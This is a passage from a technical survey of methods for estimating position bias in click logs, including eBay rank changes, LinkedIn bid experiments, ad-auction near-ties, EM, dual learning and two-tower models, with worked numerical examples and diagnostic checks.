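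Even so, the AllPairs curve closely resembled one from an experiment that swapped neighbouring results. Agarwal and colleagues also applied regression-based expectation-maximisation to the same data. That method predicts relevance from the features of each query and result instead of comparing a result with itself at different ranks, and its curve differed considerably from the experiment's. The raw CTR curve differed the most.

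The weakest part of the Google Drive estimate is the step from rank 1 to rank 2. Only about 8% of the movable pairs involved rank 1, presumably because the two rankers usually ranked the same result first. Every value on the curve is relative to rank 1, so an error in this step would scale every value below rank 1 by the same factor.

The agreement between the curves is good evidence that an existing A/B test can replace a swap experiment. It is weaker evidence that the position-based model is correct, because both curves depend on that model. On Google Drive, for example, the panel closes after a click, so users can click only one result. If this distorts the estimates, it could distort both curves in similar ways.

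### Items that change rank on their own

A shop's log can contain useful rank changes even if the shop has only ever used one ranker. On eBay, listings change rank as their popularity changes, as other listings sell, and as sellers add new ones. Aslanyan and Porwal estimated a position-bias curve from these changes alone. They started with 0.2% of searches from four months of traffic and took the top 500 listings in each, using only searches sorted by "Best Match". They compared a listing with itself at different ranks only when the date, price and query matched.

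Aslanyan and Porwal kept listings that had appeared at exactly two ranks and had been clicked at one but not the other. This left about 40,000 query-listing pairs for the website. Most had been shown far too few times to compute a CTR for each pair, so the researchers used a different calculation.

Suppose a listing with relevance r appeared once at rank a and once at rank b. The probability of a click at rank a only is p_a × r × (1 − p_b × r), and the probability of a click at rank b only is p_b × r × (1 − p_a × r). If click probabilities are low, the factors in brackets are close to 1. The first probability is then about p_a × r and the second about p_b × r, so given that exactly one click occurred, the probability that it was at rank a is

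p_a / (p_a + p_b)

The relevance has cancelled. Aslanyan and Porwal take the logarithm of this fraction for each pair, with the rank that was clicked on top, and choose the curve that makes the total as large as possible:

sum over all pairs of [ log p(clicked rank) − log( p_a + p_b ) ]

To see how much the low-click assumption matters, suppose 1,000 equally relevant listings each appear once at rank 1 and once at rank 2, with examination probabilities of 1 and 0.5.

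| Relevance | Clicked at rank 1 only | Clicked at rank 2 only | Odds | Estimated p_2/p_1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 19.8 | 9.8 | 2.02 | 0.49 |
| 0.2 | 180 | 80 | 2.25 | 0.44 |
| 0.6 | 420 | 120 | 3.5 | 0.29 |

The odds should be 2 in every row. At a relevance of 0.02 the error is negligible, but at 0.6 the curve is far too steep because the method discards listings that were clicked both times. At a relevance of 0.6, the listings get 600 clicks at rank 1 and 300 at rank 2, and 180 listings are clicked at both ranks. Discarding those listings removes 30% of the clicks at rank 1 and 60% of the clicks at rank 2.

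Aslanyan and Porwal consider a CTR of about 10% at rank 2 low enough to be safe. That CTR corresponds to the table's row for a relevance of 0.2, where the estimate is already 11% too low. For search engines with higher CTRs, they suggest keeping only listings that appeared at least once further down. This doesn't solve the problem, because the error depends mainly on the CTR at the higher of the two ranks. If the lower rank has an examination probability of 0.1 and the relevance is 0.6, the estimate is 0.04 instead of 0.1. When many listings have appeared at the same two ranks, counting all their clicks, including those on listings clicked at both ranks, and dividing the lower rank's total by the higher rank's works better. In the last row of the table, that gives 300/600 = 0.5.

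Aslanyan and Porwal checked that click probabilities on eBay were low enough for their method. They also simulated data with similar CTRs and a known position bias curve, which the method recovered closely.

The eBay curve extends to rank 500, while earlier methods had stopped at around rank 20. The method can go this far because it has only one unknown per rank, while AllPairs would need a separate average relevance for each of the 124,750 pairs of ranks. Still, 40,000 query-listing pairs provide only 160 appearances per rank on average, so the estimates for single ranks are noisy. Aslanyan and Porwal therefore also fitted a smoother curve by estimating p at ten ranks (1, 2, 4, 8, 20, 50, 100, 200, 300 and 500) and joining the estimates with straight lines on a log-log chart. On the website, the smooth curve ran through the middle of the noisy one.

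On the mobile app, the smooth curve did not show the dips described earlier towards the end of each batch of 40 results, because none of the ten chosen ranks was in the right place. Apart from these dips, the curves for the app and the website were very similar. Expectation-maximisation gave the same pattern from a different kind of data, so the dips are unlikely to be noise. An analyst who wants a smooth curve should therefore plot the rank-by-rank estimates first and choose the joining points to fit the page.

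Overall, expectation-maximisation gave higher relative propensities than the other method. Aslanyan and Porwal had no randomised experiment to show which estimates were closer to the truth.

The lack of random assignment also leaves risks that their filters can't remove. A lamp that appears on a television programme may become more attractive and move up the list the same afternoon. A click can also cause the change in rank. If a click on a listing at rank 20 raises its popularity score and moves it to rank 10, listings clicked at rank 20 will be overrepresented among those that moved, and the curve will be too flat. A company could check for this by comparing the ratios from moves up and moves down, which should be the same.

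### Tests that change bids

Another way to avoid the problem is to choose an A/B test that moved items for reasons unrelated to their appeal, as Friedberg, Yao and colleagues (2022) did at LinkedIn in *Causal Estimation of Position Bias in Recommender Systems Using Marketplace Instruments*. They argue that most tests of new rankers are unsuitable because the new ranker moves items based on better predictions of relevance.

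This objection is weaker against intervention harvesting, which compares the same item for the same user and query. It is serious when an analyst compares an advertiser's average CTR at different positions, because a better ranker might move an ad up for people who are likely to click it and down for everyone else. The ad would then get more clicks at high positions even if position had no effect.

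Friedberg and colleagues instead used an experiment with a new automatic bidding system. The system changed advertisers' bids, and so where their ads appeared in the feed, but not LinkedIn's predictions of who would click. Their method treats the experiment as an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects clicks only through position. In the simplest case, the analyst divides the difference in CTR between the two arms by the difference in average position. If the new system moved an ad up by half a place on average and raised its CTR by 0.035 percentage points, the effect would be 0.07 percentage points per place.

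The data covered 44 million ad views on a single day. For one large campaign, moving up one place raised the CTR by 0.07 percentage points (standard error 0.03), about 12% of its estimated baseline of 0.58%. An ordinary regression that ignored the experiment estimated the increase at 0.04 points.

The estimate of 0.07 points controls for predicted CTR, and without that control it was 0.12. The control should have made little difference if the experiment had moved ads for reasons unrelated to their appeal. The drop suggests that the new system may have raised bids more for people who were likely to click, though the estimates are imprecise enough for chance to explain some of the drop. Also, 43% of the 30 campaigns with the most views had no significant change in position, so they could not provide a reliable estimate.

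The method also assumes that moving up one place has the same effect anywhere in the list, whether an ad moves from second to first or from thirtieth to twenty-ninth. The curves from search and hotel lists make this unlikely. The problem is clearer in LinkedIn's list of people a user may know, where Friedberg and colleagues estimated that moving up one place raised the chance of an invitation by 3.8 to 6.3 percentage points. In their simplest model, the chance starts at about 19% and falls by 3.8 points per place, so it would reach zero after about five places. The result is good evidence that position matters on that page, but it can't be used as a position-bias curve.

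Goldman and Rao (2015), in *Experiments as Instruments*, used the same general idea for search ads and found that position effects differed between ads.

### Near-ties in ad auctions

An analyst can also compare ads that barely won a position with ads that barely missed it, a method called regression discontinuity. Narayanan and Kalyanam (2015), in *Position Effects in Search Advertising and their Moderators*, applied it to ads on search results pages, where an auction sets the order.

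Google ranked ads by AdRank, which was the advertiser's bid multiplied by a quality score that depended mainly on expected CTR. Better ads and higher bidders therefore tended to appear higher, and a simple comparison of CTRs across positions would count their advantages as an effect of position. An advertiser can't fully solve this by randomising its own bids, because its position also depends on competitors' bids, which may rise or fall at times when the advertiser's own clicks would change anyway.

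Suppose a retailer has an AdRank of 6.02 one Monday and its nearest rival has 6.00, so the retailer gets the higher position. The next Monday, the retailer has 5.98 and the rival still has 6.00, so the retailer gets the lower position. Almost nothing has changed except the position, so the difference in the retailer's CTR between the two days is a reasonable estimate of the position effect. An estimate from one such pair would be very noisy, so the method averages over many pairs.

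*Method and System for Measuring the Effectiveness of Search Advertising*, a patent application by Kalyanam and Narayanan (2013), describes the steps. The analyst computes the difference in AdRank between two neighbouring ads and keeps only the cases where it is very close to zero, for example within 5% of its standard deviation. The analyst then compares the CTRs on the two sides of zero for the same advertiser, keyword, type of keyword match and day of the week, and repeats the calculation with wider and narrower limits to see whether the result changes.

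A regression can also allow for the CTR changing gradually with AdRank. *Performative Power* (2022) gives the version for the top two positions:

CTR = a + b × T + c × z + d × z × T + keyword effect

where z is the AdRank score measured from the cutoff, and T is 1 for the higher position and 0 for the lower one. The terms with c and d let the CTR rise or fall with the score at a different rate on each side. What remains is b, the jump in CTR exactly where the two ads tie.

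Normally, only the search engine knows every bidder's AdRank. Narayanan and Kalyanam had data from four retailers, one of which had bought the other three but let them keep advertising separately for a while. The patent application started with 23.7 million daily records and kept 330,336 in which two of the four retailers had neighbouring ads and complete data. Restricting the sample to near-ties reduces the number further.

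Narayanan and Kalyanam found much smaller effects than a simple comparison of CTRs would suggest, and only at some positions. Zimmerman (2015), in *Sridhar Narayanan*, a Stanford article about the research, quotes Narayanan as saying the effects were sometimes a third or a fourth of the size of correlational estimates. The article gives these figures:

| Move | Increase in clicks |
|---|---|
| Up to the top ad below the search box or in the right-hand column | about 20% |
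| From position 3 to 2 | none |
| From position 4 to 3 | 10.7% |
| From position 6 to 5 | 16.7% |
| From position 7 to 6 | 19.5% |
| From position 8 to 7 | none |

If the higher position gets 20% more clicks, the lower one gets 1/1.2 = 83% as many. In absolute terms, *Performative Power* estimates the difference between the top two positions at 0.0048 clicks per impression, or about five extra clicks per 1,000 impressions.

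The effects did not shrink steadily down the page. Zimmerman reports that position 3 in the right-hand column was next to the first unpaid result, and that positions 5 to 8 came into view only after scrolling. A smooth curve would have hidden both features. The effects were also stronger for smaller advertisers and for people with little experience of the advertiser for that keyword. They were weaker at weekends and for searches that named a specific brand or product.

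The size of the correction depends on the data and the analysis. The earlier patent application reported the opposite, that simple comparisons understated the effect of position. In principle, simple comparisons could overstate or understate the effect, since advertisers may bid more when their ads are doing well or bid less when they expect plenty of visitors anyway.

Regression discontinuity is valid only if the ads on either side of the tie are alike. Kalyanam and Narayanan argue that advertisers can't place themselves just above a rival because they don't know the rival's AdRank. Peng and Ning (2019), in *Regression Discontinuity Design under Self-selection*, studied a different cutoff on Bing, the minimum score an ad needs to appear at all. They found that bids often differed between the two sides, and they suggest that low-quality advertisers may be willing to pay more. In a simple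 case, the error is the difference in a characteristic across the cutoff times that characteristic's effect on clicks. For example, if well-known brands are 5 percentage points more common among ads just above the cutoff and have a CTR 2 points higher, the estimate will be 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 points too high, about a fifth of the 0.48-point difference between the top two positions. Analysts can find such differences by plotting each recorded characteristic against the score, but they can't check unrecorded ones.

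The estimate also applies only to ads that nearly tied. Friedberg and colleagues consider this a serious limitation. They contrast their own estimate of 12% with an unpublished one by Hermle and Martini, who used near-ties and found that moving from the second ad position to the first raised the CTR by 51%. They attribute the gap to the equal relevance scores of the tied ads. A simpler explanation is that Hermle and Martini measured only the top two positions, where position often has the largest effect, while the LinkedIn figure is an average over up to 30 places in a feed.

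## Estimating bias and relevance together

In some services, an item hardly ever appears at two ranks for the same query. In email search, for example, only the mailbox's owner sees the results, and they may never repeat the search. An analyst can instead predict each item's relevance from its features, such as its age or how well its text matches the query, and attribute the remaining differences in clicks to rank. The accuracy of the resulting curve depends on those predictions, a problem avoided by comparing the same item at different ranks.

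### Expectation-maximisation

Expectation-maximisation (EM) is a standard way to fit the position-based model. The analyst starts with a guess for every examination probability p and every relevance r, then repeats two steps. For each impression, the expectation step uses the current guesses to calculate the probability that the user looked at the item and the probability that the item was relevant to that user, meaning that the user would click it after looking. The maximisation step averages these probabilities to get new guesses.

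A click answers both questions, because under the model the user must have looked and found the item relevant. For an impression without a click, the probabilities are

P(looked, given no click) = p(1 − r) / (1 − pr)

P(relevant, given no click) = (1 − p)r / (1 − pr)

Take a lamp with p = 0.5 and r = 0.4. The model expects 1,000 impressions to divide like this:

| | Relevant to the user | Not relevant |
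|---|---|---|
| Looked | 200 (the clicks) | 300 |
| Did not look | 200 | 300 |

The user looked at the lamp in 300 of the 800 impressions without a click, so the updated chance of examination is 300/800 = 0.375. The lamp was relevant in 200 of the 800, so the updated chance of relevance is 0.25. Both are lower than the starting guesses because a missing click is some evidence against both examination and relevance.

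In the maximisation step, the new p for a rank is the average chance of examination over all impressions at that rank, counting each click as 1. The new r for an item is the average chance of relevance over all of its impressions. Suppose the lamp really got 150 clicks in 1,000 impressions and was the only item at its rank. The new values are

p = (150 + 850 × 0.375) / 1,000 = 0.469

r = (150 + 850 × 0.25) / 1,000 = 0.363

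Their product is 0.170, closer to the observed CTR of 0.15 than the original 0.2. Further rounds bring it to 0.15, but the final p and r depend on the starting guesses:

| Starting p | Starting r | Final p | Final r | Final p × r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.447 | 0.336 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.896 | 0.167 | 0.15 |

EM can't supply information that the log lacks. Separating position bias from relevance still requires a way to compare ranks, either through items that appear at more than one rank or through an assumption about which items are alike.

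An analyst can also adjust p and r directly to improve the fit, a method called gradient ascent, instead of using EM's two steps. *CLAX* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) compared the two methods on 10 million sessions from the Russian search engine Yandex. EM took 172 minutes to fit the position-based model and gradient ascent took less than five, with equally good click predictions. Some of the difference comes from the hardware, since EM ran on an ordinary processor and gradient ascent on a graphics processor. Both methods maximise the same likelihood, so gradient ascent can't distinguish between the two rows of the last table either.

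### Replacing each item's relevance with a regression

Ordinary EM estimates a separate relevance for each query-item pair. Wang and colleagues could not do this for Google's email and file search. Privacy rules could keep them from using query and document identifiers, all the clicks on a document might come from one person, and new messages soon made old ones irrelevant.

Their regression-based EM keeps the expectation step and the update for p, but predicts relevance from the features the ranker already uses. For each impression, it draws a label of 1 or 0 using the probability from the expectation step. A clicked impression always gets a 1, and an unclicked impression of the lamp above gets a 1 with probability 0.25. A classifier made of many small decision trees then learns to predict the labels from the features, and its predictions become the new relevances. On the email data, the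 relevance model stopped improving after about ten rounds.

Wang and colleagues compared this with a simpler approach, which trains one model to predict clicks using rank as an extra feature. Both fitted the clicks about equally well, with EM slightly better on email and slightly worse on files, but EM's curves were much closer to those from randomised swaps. When the researchers removed the rank terms from the simpler model and ranked results by what was left, the mean reciprocal rank was 4.44% lower on email and 3.10% lower on files than with a model that had ignored position. If rank and the other features are closely correlated, a model can attribute a click to either and predict equally well.

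Regression-based EM can make the same kind of mistake. Suppose the CTR is 0.4 at rank 1 and 0.1 at rank 2, and position and relevance each account for a factor of two, so the true relative propensity is 0.5. If the features don't help predict relevance, the regression gives every item the same value, and the estimate is the raw ratio, 0.25. If an item's rank can be inferred from its features, for example because they include the score used to sort the items, the regression can fit the whole decline as a difference in relevance, and the estimate could be as high as 1. A good estimate needs features that predict relevance but take similar values at different ranks.

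This dependence on features may be why the method's accuracy has varied. Its estimates were close to the results of the swap experiments by Wang and colleagues but did not match the experimental curve in the later Google Drive comparison. Researchers continue to build on the method. *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* runs it separately for each cluster of users, and in a simulation of one million sessions, the resulting ranker outperformed those that used a single curve for everyone.

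### Dual learning

In *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Unbiased Propensity Estimation*, Ai, Bi and colleagues (2018) train a ranker and an examination model at the same time. In the position-based model, the probability of a click is the product of examination probability and relevance, so dividing it by either one leaves the other. Their dual learning algorithm therefore trains the ranker on clicks weighted by inverse examination probability, and the examination model on the same clicks weighted by inverse relevance. Both models update after every batch of searches, using each other's latest estimates.

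A results page always shows the same two lamps in the same order. In 1,000 searches, the upper lamp gets 400 clicks and the lower one gets 100. If the ranker currently rates the upper lamp as twice as relevant, the examination model counts each click at rank 2 twice to correct for the difference in relevance. This gives 200 clicks against 400, or a relative propensity of 0.5. The ranker then also counts each click at rank 2 twice, to correct for position. It gets the same totals, so its rating doesn't change.

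A ranker that rated the lamps as equal would be just as stable. The relative propensity would be 100/400 = 0.25, so each click at rank 2 would count four times and both lamps would have 400 weighted clicks. As with EM, the two models can be consistent with each other but wrong.

Dual learning differs from EM mainly in how it treats missing clicks. EM estimates the probability that the user looked at each unclicked item, while dual learning uses unclicked items only for comparison with clicked ones. Dual learning also trains the ranker to put the items on a page in the right order, whereas EM fits a model to predict each click. Dual learning's examination probabilities add up to 1 across the page, which is unrealistic, but only their ratios affect the weights.

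Errors in estimated relevance carry over to the estimated bias curve. Ai and colleagues derive a formula showing that if items at rank 1 are really twice as relevant as those at rank 2 but the ranker estimates a factor of 1.5, the estimated relative propensity will be 1.5/2 = 75% of the true value. They also argue that training will find the best ranker and the best curve if the ranker's error has no local minimum where training could get stuck. The deep neural network they used may not meet this condition.

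In a simulation, the dual learning ranker performed about as well as one corrected with a position-bias curve estimated from two million shuffled searches. It did better when users' behaviour changed, because it re-estimates the curve from the training clicks. When position bias weakened after the shuffling experiment, the ranker using the old curve did worse than one with no correction. However, the simulated users followed the position-based model, and the log came from a weak ranker trained on 1% of the data. A weak ranker scatters similar items across the page, which makes the curve easier to estimate.

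### Two-tower models

The additive version of the position-based model often takes the form of a two-tower model, which consists of two neural networks. The relevance tower turns an item's features into an item score s. The bias tower turns the rank, and sometimes other information such as the type of device, into a score b_k. The model adds the scores and converts the sum into a probability:

P(click) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b_k + s))

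After training, the company ranks items by s alone. Hager and colleagues cite examples from YouTube, Airbnb and Yandex.

The odds of a click are the probability of a click divided by the probability of no click, and b_k + s is the logarithm of those odds. The rank term e^(b_k − b_1) is therefore an odds ratio, not a ratio of CTRs. The table shows what happens when moving from rank 1 to rank k halves the odds.

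| CTR at rank 1 | Odds at rank 1 | Odds at rank k | CTR at rank k | CTR ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| 0.02 | 0.0204 | 0.0102 | 0.0101 | 0.505 |

With CTRs of a few per cent, an analyst can treat the odds ratio as a relative propensity without much error, but with higher CTRs this would exaggerate position bias. The analyst can get a ratio of CTRs from the model by predicting the CTR of the same items at both ranks and dividing one average by the other.

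The additive model also implies that weaker items lose a larger share of their clicks when they move down, as in the earlier examples of trust and early stopping, whereas under the position-based model every item loses the same share. Multiplying the two towers' outputs instead of adding them gives the position-based model.

### When similar items can stand in for the same item

Earlier researchers had reported that two-tower models got worse as the rankers that produced their training clicks got better. This would be a serious problem, because companies keep trying to improve their rankers. In *Unidentified and Confounded?*, Hager and colleagues examined two possible causes. Good rankers might move items between positions too little for the curve to be identifiable, or they might make rank and relevance so correlated that the model can't separate their effects.

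Researchers have found that a model can recover the position-bias curve even if every item stays at the same rank, as long as it predicts relevance from features and similar items appear at different ranks. Suppose two green banker's lamps have nearly the same price and rating, and one is always at rank 1 and the other always at rank 2. If small differences in features cause only small differences in predicted relevance, the model must attribute most of the gap in clicks to rank.

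The proof compares two sets of scores that fit the log equally well. Let Δ_k be the difference between their scores for rank k. If items with features x and x′ appear at ranks k and k′, then

|Δ_k − Δ_k′| ≤ 2L × (distance between x and x′)

where L is the fastest rate at which the item score can change as the features change. If the features are identical, the distance is zero, and both ranks must shift by the same amount, as they would if a single item had appeared at both. If L is 1 and the distance is 0.1, the odds ratio between the two ranks is uncertain by a factor of up to e^0.2 = 1.22. Over nine such links, from rank 1 to rank 10, the uncertainty could reach a factor of e^1.8, or about six.

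Close matches become rarer with more features, and a deep network can give very different scores to nearly identical items, which makes L large. Hager and colleagues therefore recommend fewer features and a simpler relevance tower when a company has no randomised data. Extra inputs to the bias tower also make the links harder to find. With five ranks, three types of content and two types of device, similar items have to connect 30 combinations.

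They tested the theory with simulated clicks on a public Bing search dataset with about 31,500 queries and 136 features per result. The simulated odds of a click at rank k were 1/k of the odds at rank 1. They showed results in random order for a chosen share of searches and used a strong ranker's order for the rest. When the relevance tower had the right form, the model recovered the curve even with no random searches. A model with a separate relevance value for each query-result pair recovered it at every level of randomness they tried except zero.

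### How the logging ranker can make a wrong model worse

If a model is identifiable and can match users' true click probabilities, the logging ranker has no effect on the estimated curve. The ranker only determines how many impressions each item gets at each rank. These counts weight the model's errors, which are all zero if the model is correct. In the simulation, when the curve was identifiable, the correct models gave the same curve however random the rankings were.

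The weights do affect a model that can't match the true probabilities. Training makes the model's errors average to zero over the impressions at each rank. If the model underrates the items that the ranker tends to put at a rank, training raises that rank's score to compensate.

For example, suppose shoppers click lamps with good photographs 40% of the time and other lamps 20% of the time, and rank makes no difference. The model's inputs include nothing about photographs, so it gives all lamps the same item score. The table shows the model's estimates when equal numbers of both kinds appear overall.

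| Share of good photographs at rank 1 | CTR at rank 1 | CTR at rank 2 | Estimated odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.38 |

Leaving photograph quality out of the model does not distort the estimated position-bias curve when items are ordered at random, but when items with better photographs are ranked higher, the model estimates strong position bias even though there is none.

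Hager and colleagues simulated three kinds of wrong model:

- The relevance tower was linear, but users' preferences were not.
- The ranker had used all 136 features, but the two-tower model had only the first 100.
- The ranker had sorted results directly by human judges' ratings, which the features can't fully predict.

All three produced a wrong curve, and the error grew as the rankings became less random. A ranker that put the least relevant results at the top caused errors as large as a good ranker did, so the problem is that relevant results are placed unevenly across positions. A small error remained even when every search had a random order, because the models themselves were wrong.

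Missing features are probably the most common case in practice, since companies often change rankings by business rules they don't record. Sorting by judges' ratings is a flaw in how researchers simulate good rankers, and it contributed to the original reports. When Hager and colleagues replaced that sorting with a neural network trained on the same ratings, most of the apparent harm from good rankers disappeared.

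They also tried a correction that divides each impression's contribution to the training error by the probability that the system would show that item at that rank. They estimated this probability by counting how often the system had done so. In the photograph example with a 90% share, the correction makes both kinds of lamp count equally at both ranks, and the odds ratio returns to 1. The weights serve the same purpose as those in intervention harvesting.

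When the rankings had any randomness, the correction removed the additional error due to the ranker, and the estimates no longer depended on how random the rankings were. It did not remove the model's own error. It also did not help when the order was fixed, because weighting the recorded impressions cannot replace ones that never happened. Hager and colleagues present the correction mainly as evidence that they had found the right mechanism. They recommend fixing the model first, and note that using the correction in practice would need better estimates of the display probabilities and less noisy weights.

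The simulated users also followed the additive model, so the results don't show how two-tower models behave when users stop at the first good result. *A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank* (2025) notes that another way of correcting for the ranker's influence can correct too much or too little. *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (2026) notes that propensity-based methods don't usually measure how much bias remains in the learned relevance.

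### Two estimators from a travel site

Viator, a site that sells tours and activities, shows its search results in a grid. In *LLMs for estimating positional bias in logged interaction data*, Petrov, Murtagh and Nagesh (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to score how well each result matched its query, from 0 to 100. For each score, they divided the CTR at each position by the CTR of results with the same score at the top position, then averaged these ratios. The model had not been trained on Viator's clicks, so the site's position bias could not have affected its scores.

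The method assumes that, among results with the same score, those in higher positions are no more relevant. This is doubtful if Viator's ranker uses information that the language model's scores don't reflect, such as how often people book a tour. Better tours would then still be nearer the top, and the curve would be too steep. Petrov and colleagues checked the assumption by estimating separate curves for results with fair, good and excellent scores, and the three curves nearly coincided. This supports the assumption but doesn't prove it, because the ranker could favour better tours by about the same factor in all three groups.

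The estimates showed that attention did not simply decline with rank. In the second row of the grid, the fourth result got about 10% more attention than the third, perhaps because it was at the edge of the screen. In the third row, the difference between left and right almost vanished.

*Linear-PAL* (Pawar, 2026) took a different approach to the same site, using 4.2 million records. Position bias there was so strong that rank alone predicted clicks with an AUC of about 0.81, meaning that a randomly chosen clicked record had a higher position than a randomly chosen unclicked one about 81% of the time. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1. Pawar compared a logistic regression with a model that combined a neural network and decision trees. The regression had a separate weight for each feature at each rank and a very heavy penalty on large weights.

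| Model | AUC for clicks | AUC for relevance | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network and trees | 0.819 | 0.674 | 1,762 seconds |
| Penalised logistic regression | 0.816 | 0.763 | 41 seconds |

The more flexible model predicted clicks slightly better but did much worse on Pawar's measure of ranking quality without position bias. Pawar attributes the worse ranking to the model relying on rank instead of learning which tours people liked. The logistic regression had the same problem when it used an ordinary penalty, so the heavy penalty may matter more than the simpler form. The comparison doesn't show whether a neural network would do as well with an equally heavy penalty.

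### A distribution for each value

Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis estimate a probability distribution, rather than a single number, for each examination probability and each relevance. They use beta distributions, which cover the values from 0 to 1 and can be anything from flat to sharply peaked. A neural network predicts the centre and concentration of each item's relevance distribution, while the model learns each rank's examination distribution directly.

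Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis tested the model with 100,000 simulated searches on each of two public datasets, showing five results at a time. The true examination probabilities were 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5. The best version of the model produced distributions centred close to these values, while an ordinary position-based model gave estimates that were too low for the first three ranks. The best version also predicted new clicks better and needed only about 100 passes through the data, whereas the ordinary model was still improving after 1,200. They suggest that the new model benefits from starting with nearly flat distributions, since the ordinary model must start from a specific guess that is almost certainly wrong.

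The distributions depended heavily on the details of training. The most direct method left them almost flat. A more stable version made them narrow but centred them too low, so they nearly excluded the true values. The best version calculated the likelihood in two stages, averaging over possible relevances separately for each sampled set of examination probabilities.

Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis warn against treating the width of a distribution as an exact measure of uncertainty. Training adjusts the distributions to make the observed clicks as likely as possible. In theory, the distributions score best when they put all their weight on one best-fitting set of values, even if other sets fit equally well. With enough training, they could therefore shrink to points while the true uncertainty stayed the same.

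Stopping early helps prevent this, and so does a bonus for wider distributions, but the width then depends partly on the analyst's choices. A bonus weight of 0.001 made the model less confident about relevance with almost no loss of accuracy, while a weight of 0.25 made the position-bias distributions too wide to be useful. No standard test can show which width is right, so Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis judged the distributions for the five ranks by eye. They call the method a useful heuristic.

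The model also treats every value as independent of the others, so it can't represent the scaling problem described earlier. Separate distributions can show that the examination probabilities and the relevances are uncertain, but not that higher examination probabilities require lower relevances.

A simpler check is to fit an ordinary model many times from different starting guesses and see how much the relative propensities vary. In the simulations, the distributions for the five ranks were about as wide as the spread of the ordinary model's estimates over 15 runs. Wide variation between fits to the same log may mean the log does not determine the curve. Close agreement is weaker evidence, because a model that lacks an important feature can give the same wrong curve every time.

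## Testing whether one number per rank is enough

An estimator can return the same curve every time and still be wrong, because the position-based model allows only one examination probability for each rank. Data from a log with swaps can contradict the model's predictions. The table lists five checks.

| Check | Prediction of the position-based model | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Compute the ratio separately for strong and weak items | Same ratio | Trust bias or early stopping |
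| Compare the direct ratio p_3/p_1 with the product through rank 2 | Same value | Clicks depend on which items moved or on their neighbours |
| Compare an item's CTR below a good item and below a poor one | Same CTR | Early stopping if the CTR is lower below the good item |
| Compute the ratio for each device, query type and period | Same ratio | Different groups need different curves, or the page or log has changed |
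| Predict clicks on items at ranks where the model has not seen them | Errors no larger than chance | One of the above, depending on where the errors are |

### Running the checks

For the first check, the analyst divides the swapped items into two groups by relevance. Suppose each group has 10,000 impressions at each rank.

| | CTR at rank 1 | CTR at rank 3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong items | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
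| Weak items | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.40 |

The variance formula for a direct ratio gives 0.00055 for the strong group and 0.0033 for the weak one, so the difference between the two logarithms has a standard error of 0.062. The observed difference is log(0.50/0.40) = 0.223, or 3.6 standard errors, which is too large to attribute to chance.

Using the same clicks to form the groups and compute the ratios can create a false difference between the groups. Suppose all items have true CTRs of 0.30 at rank 1 and 0.15 at rank 3, but by luck half have an observed CTR of 0.40 at rank 1 and the other half 0.20. An analyst who calls the first half strong will find ratios of 0.375 and 0.75, although the items don't differ. Grouping items by clicks from an earlier period, human ratings or the ranker's own scores avoids this problem. But if the measure of strength is poor, the two groups will have similar relevance,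 and the check will pass even if the effect of rank depends on relevance.

The second check compares two routes from rank 1 to rank 3. In this example, three lamps have relevances of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, in that order, and users stop at their first click, as in the cascade model. The table shows the CTRs of the two swapped lamps, averaged over both orders.

| Ranks swapped | CTR at the upper rank | CTR at the lower rank | Ratio |
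|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.10 | 0.076 | 0.76 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.40 | 0.196 | 0.49 |

The product through rank 2 is 0.60 × 0.76 = 0.456, and the direct ratio is 7% higher. Detecting such a small gap takes a lot of data, so passing the check is weak evidence for the model. The result also depends on the estimator. If the analyst had followed only the lamp that moves down in each swap, the product and the direct ratio would both have been 0.56, and the check would have passed.

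The third check is more sensitive and can use data already collected in an experiment that swaps ranks 1 and 3. The lamp at rank 2 stays where it is, so the position-based model predicts the same CTR for it in both arms. In the cascade example, its CTR is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 when the best lamp is at rank 1 and 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 when the worst lamp is there.

This check also helps separate the possible causes. Trust that depends only on rank can't change the middle lamp's CTR, because its rank hasn't changed. Competition between lamps can't change it either if users read the whole list and pick one item, because the list contains the same lamps. If the CTR is higher below the good lamp, users may be giving up after seeing a poor one. Radlinski and Joachims suggested this as the reason for a slight effect of this kind on arXiv.

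To compare devices, query types or periods, the analyst repeats the calculation used for strong and weak items. A lower CTR on phones at every rank does not fail the test, because the test compares only the ratios between ranks. With 20 groups, about one will differ significantly at the 5% level by chance alone. If a ratio changes between two periods, the analyst first checks whether the page design or the logging changed on the same date.

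For the last check, the analyst should hold out whole ranks rather than a random sample of clicks, because with a random sample a model can predict an item's clicks at rank 1 from other clicks on that item at rank 1. Chapelle and Zhang held out rank 1. Errors due to chance should shrink as the number of sessions grows, but in their data the position-based models' errors grew instead for pages with very many sessions. One of the worst errors led them to the MySpace example below.

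### Trust bias and a second number for each rank

The eye-tracking experiments left open how far users click top results because they trust the ranking. Agarwal, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Trust Bias for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank*, turned this idea into a click model. It separates whether an item is really relevant to a user from whether the user thinks so after looking at it in the list. In this model, r is the probability that the item is really relevant, and

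P(click) = p_k × [ u_k × r + v_k × (1 − r) ]

where u_k is the probability that a user who looks at a relevant item at rank k clicks it, and v_k is the same probability for an irrelevant item. Trust bias makes v_k larger near the top. Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020), in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*, rearrange the formula as

P(click) = a_k × r + b_k

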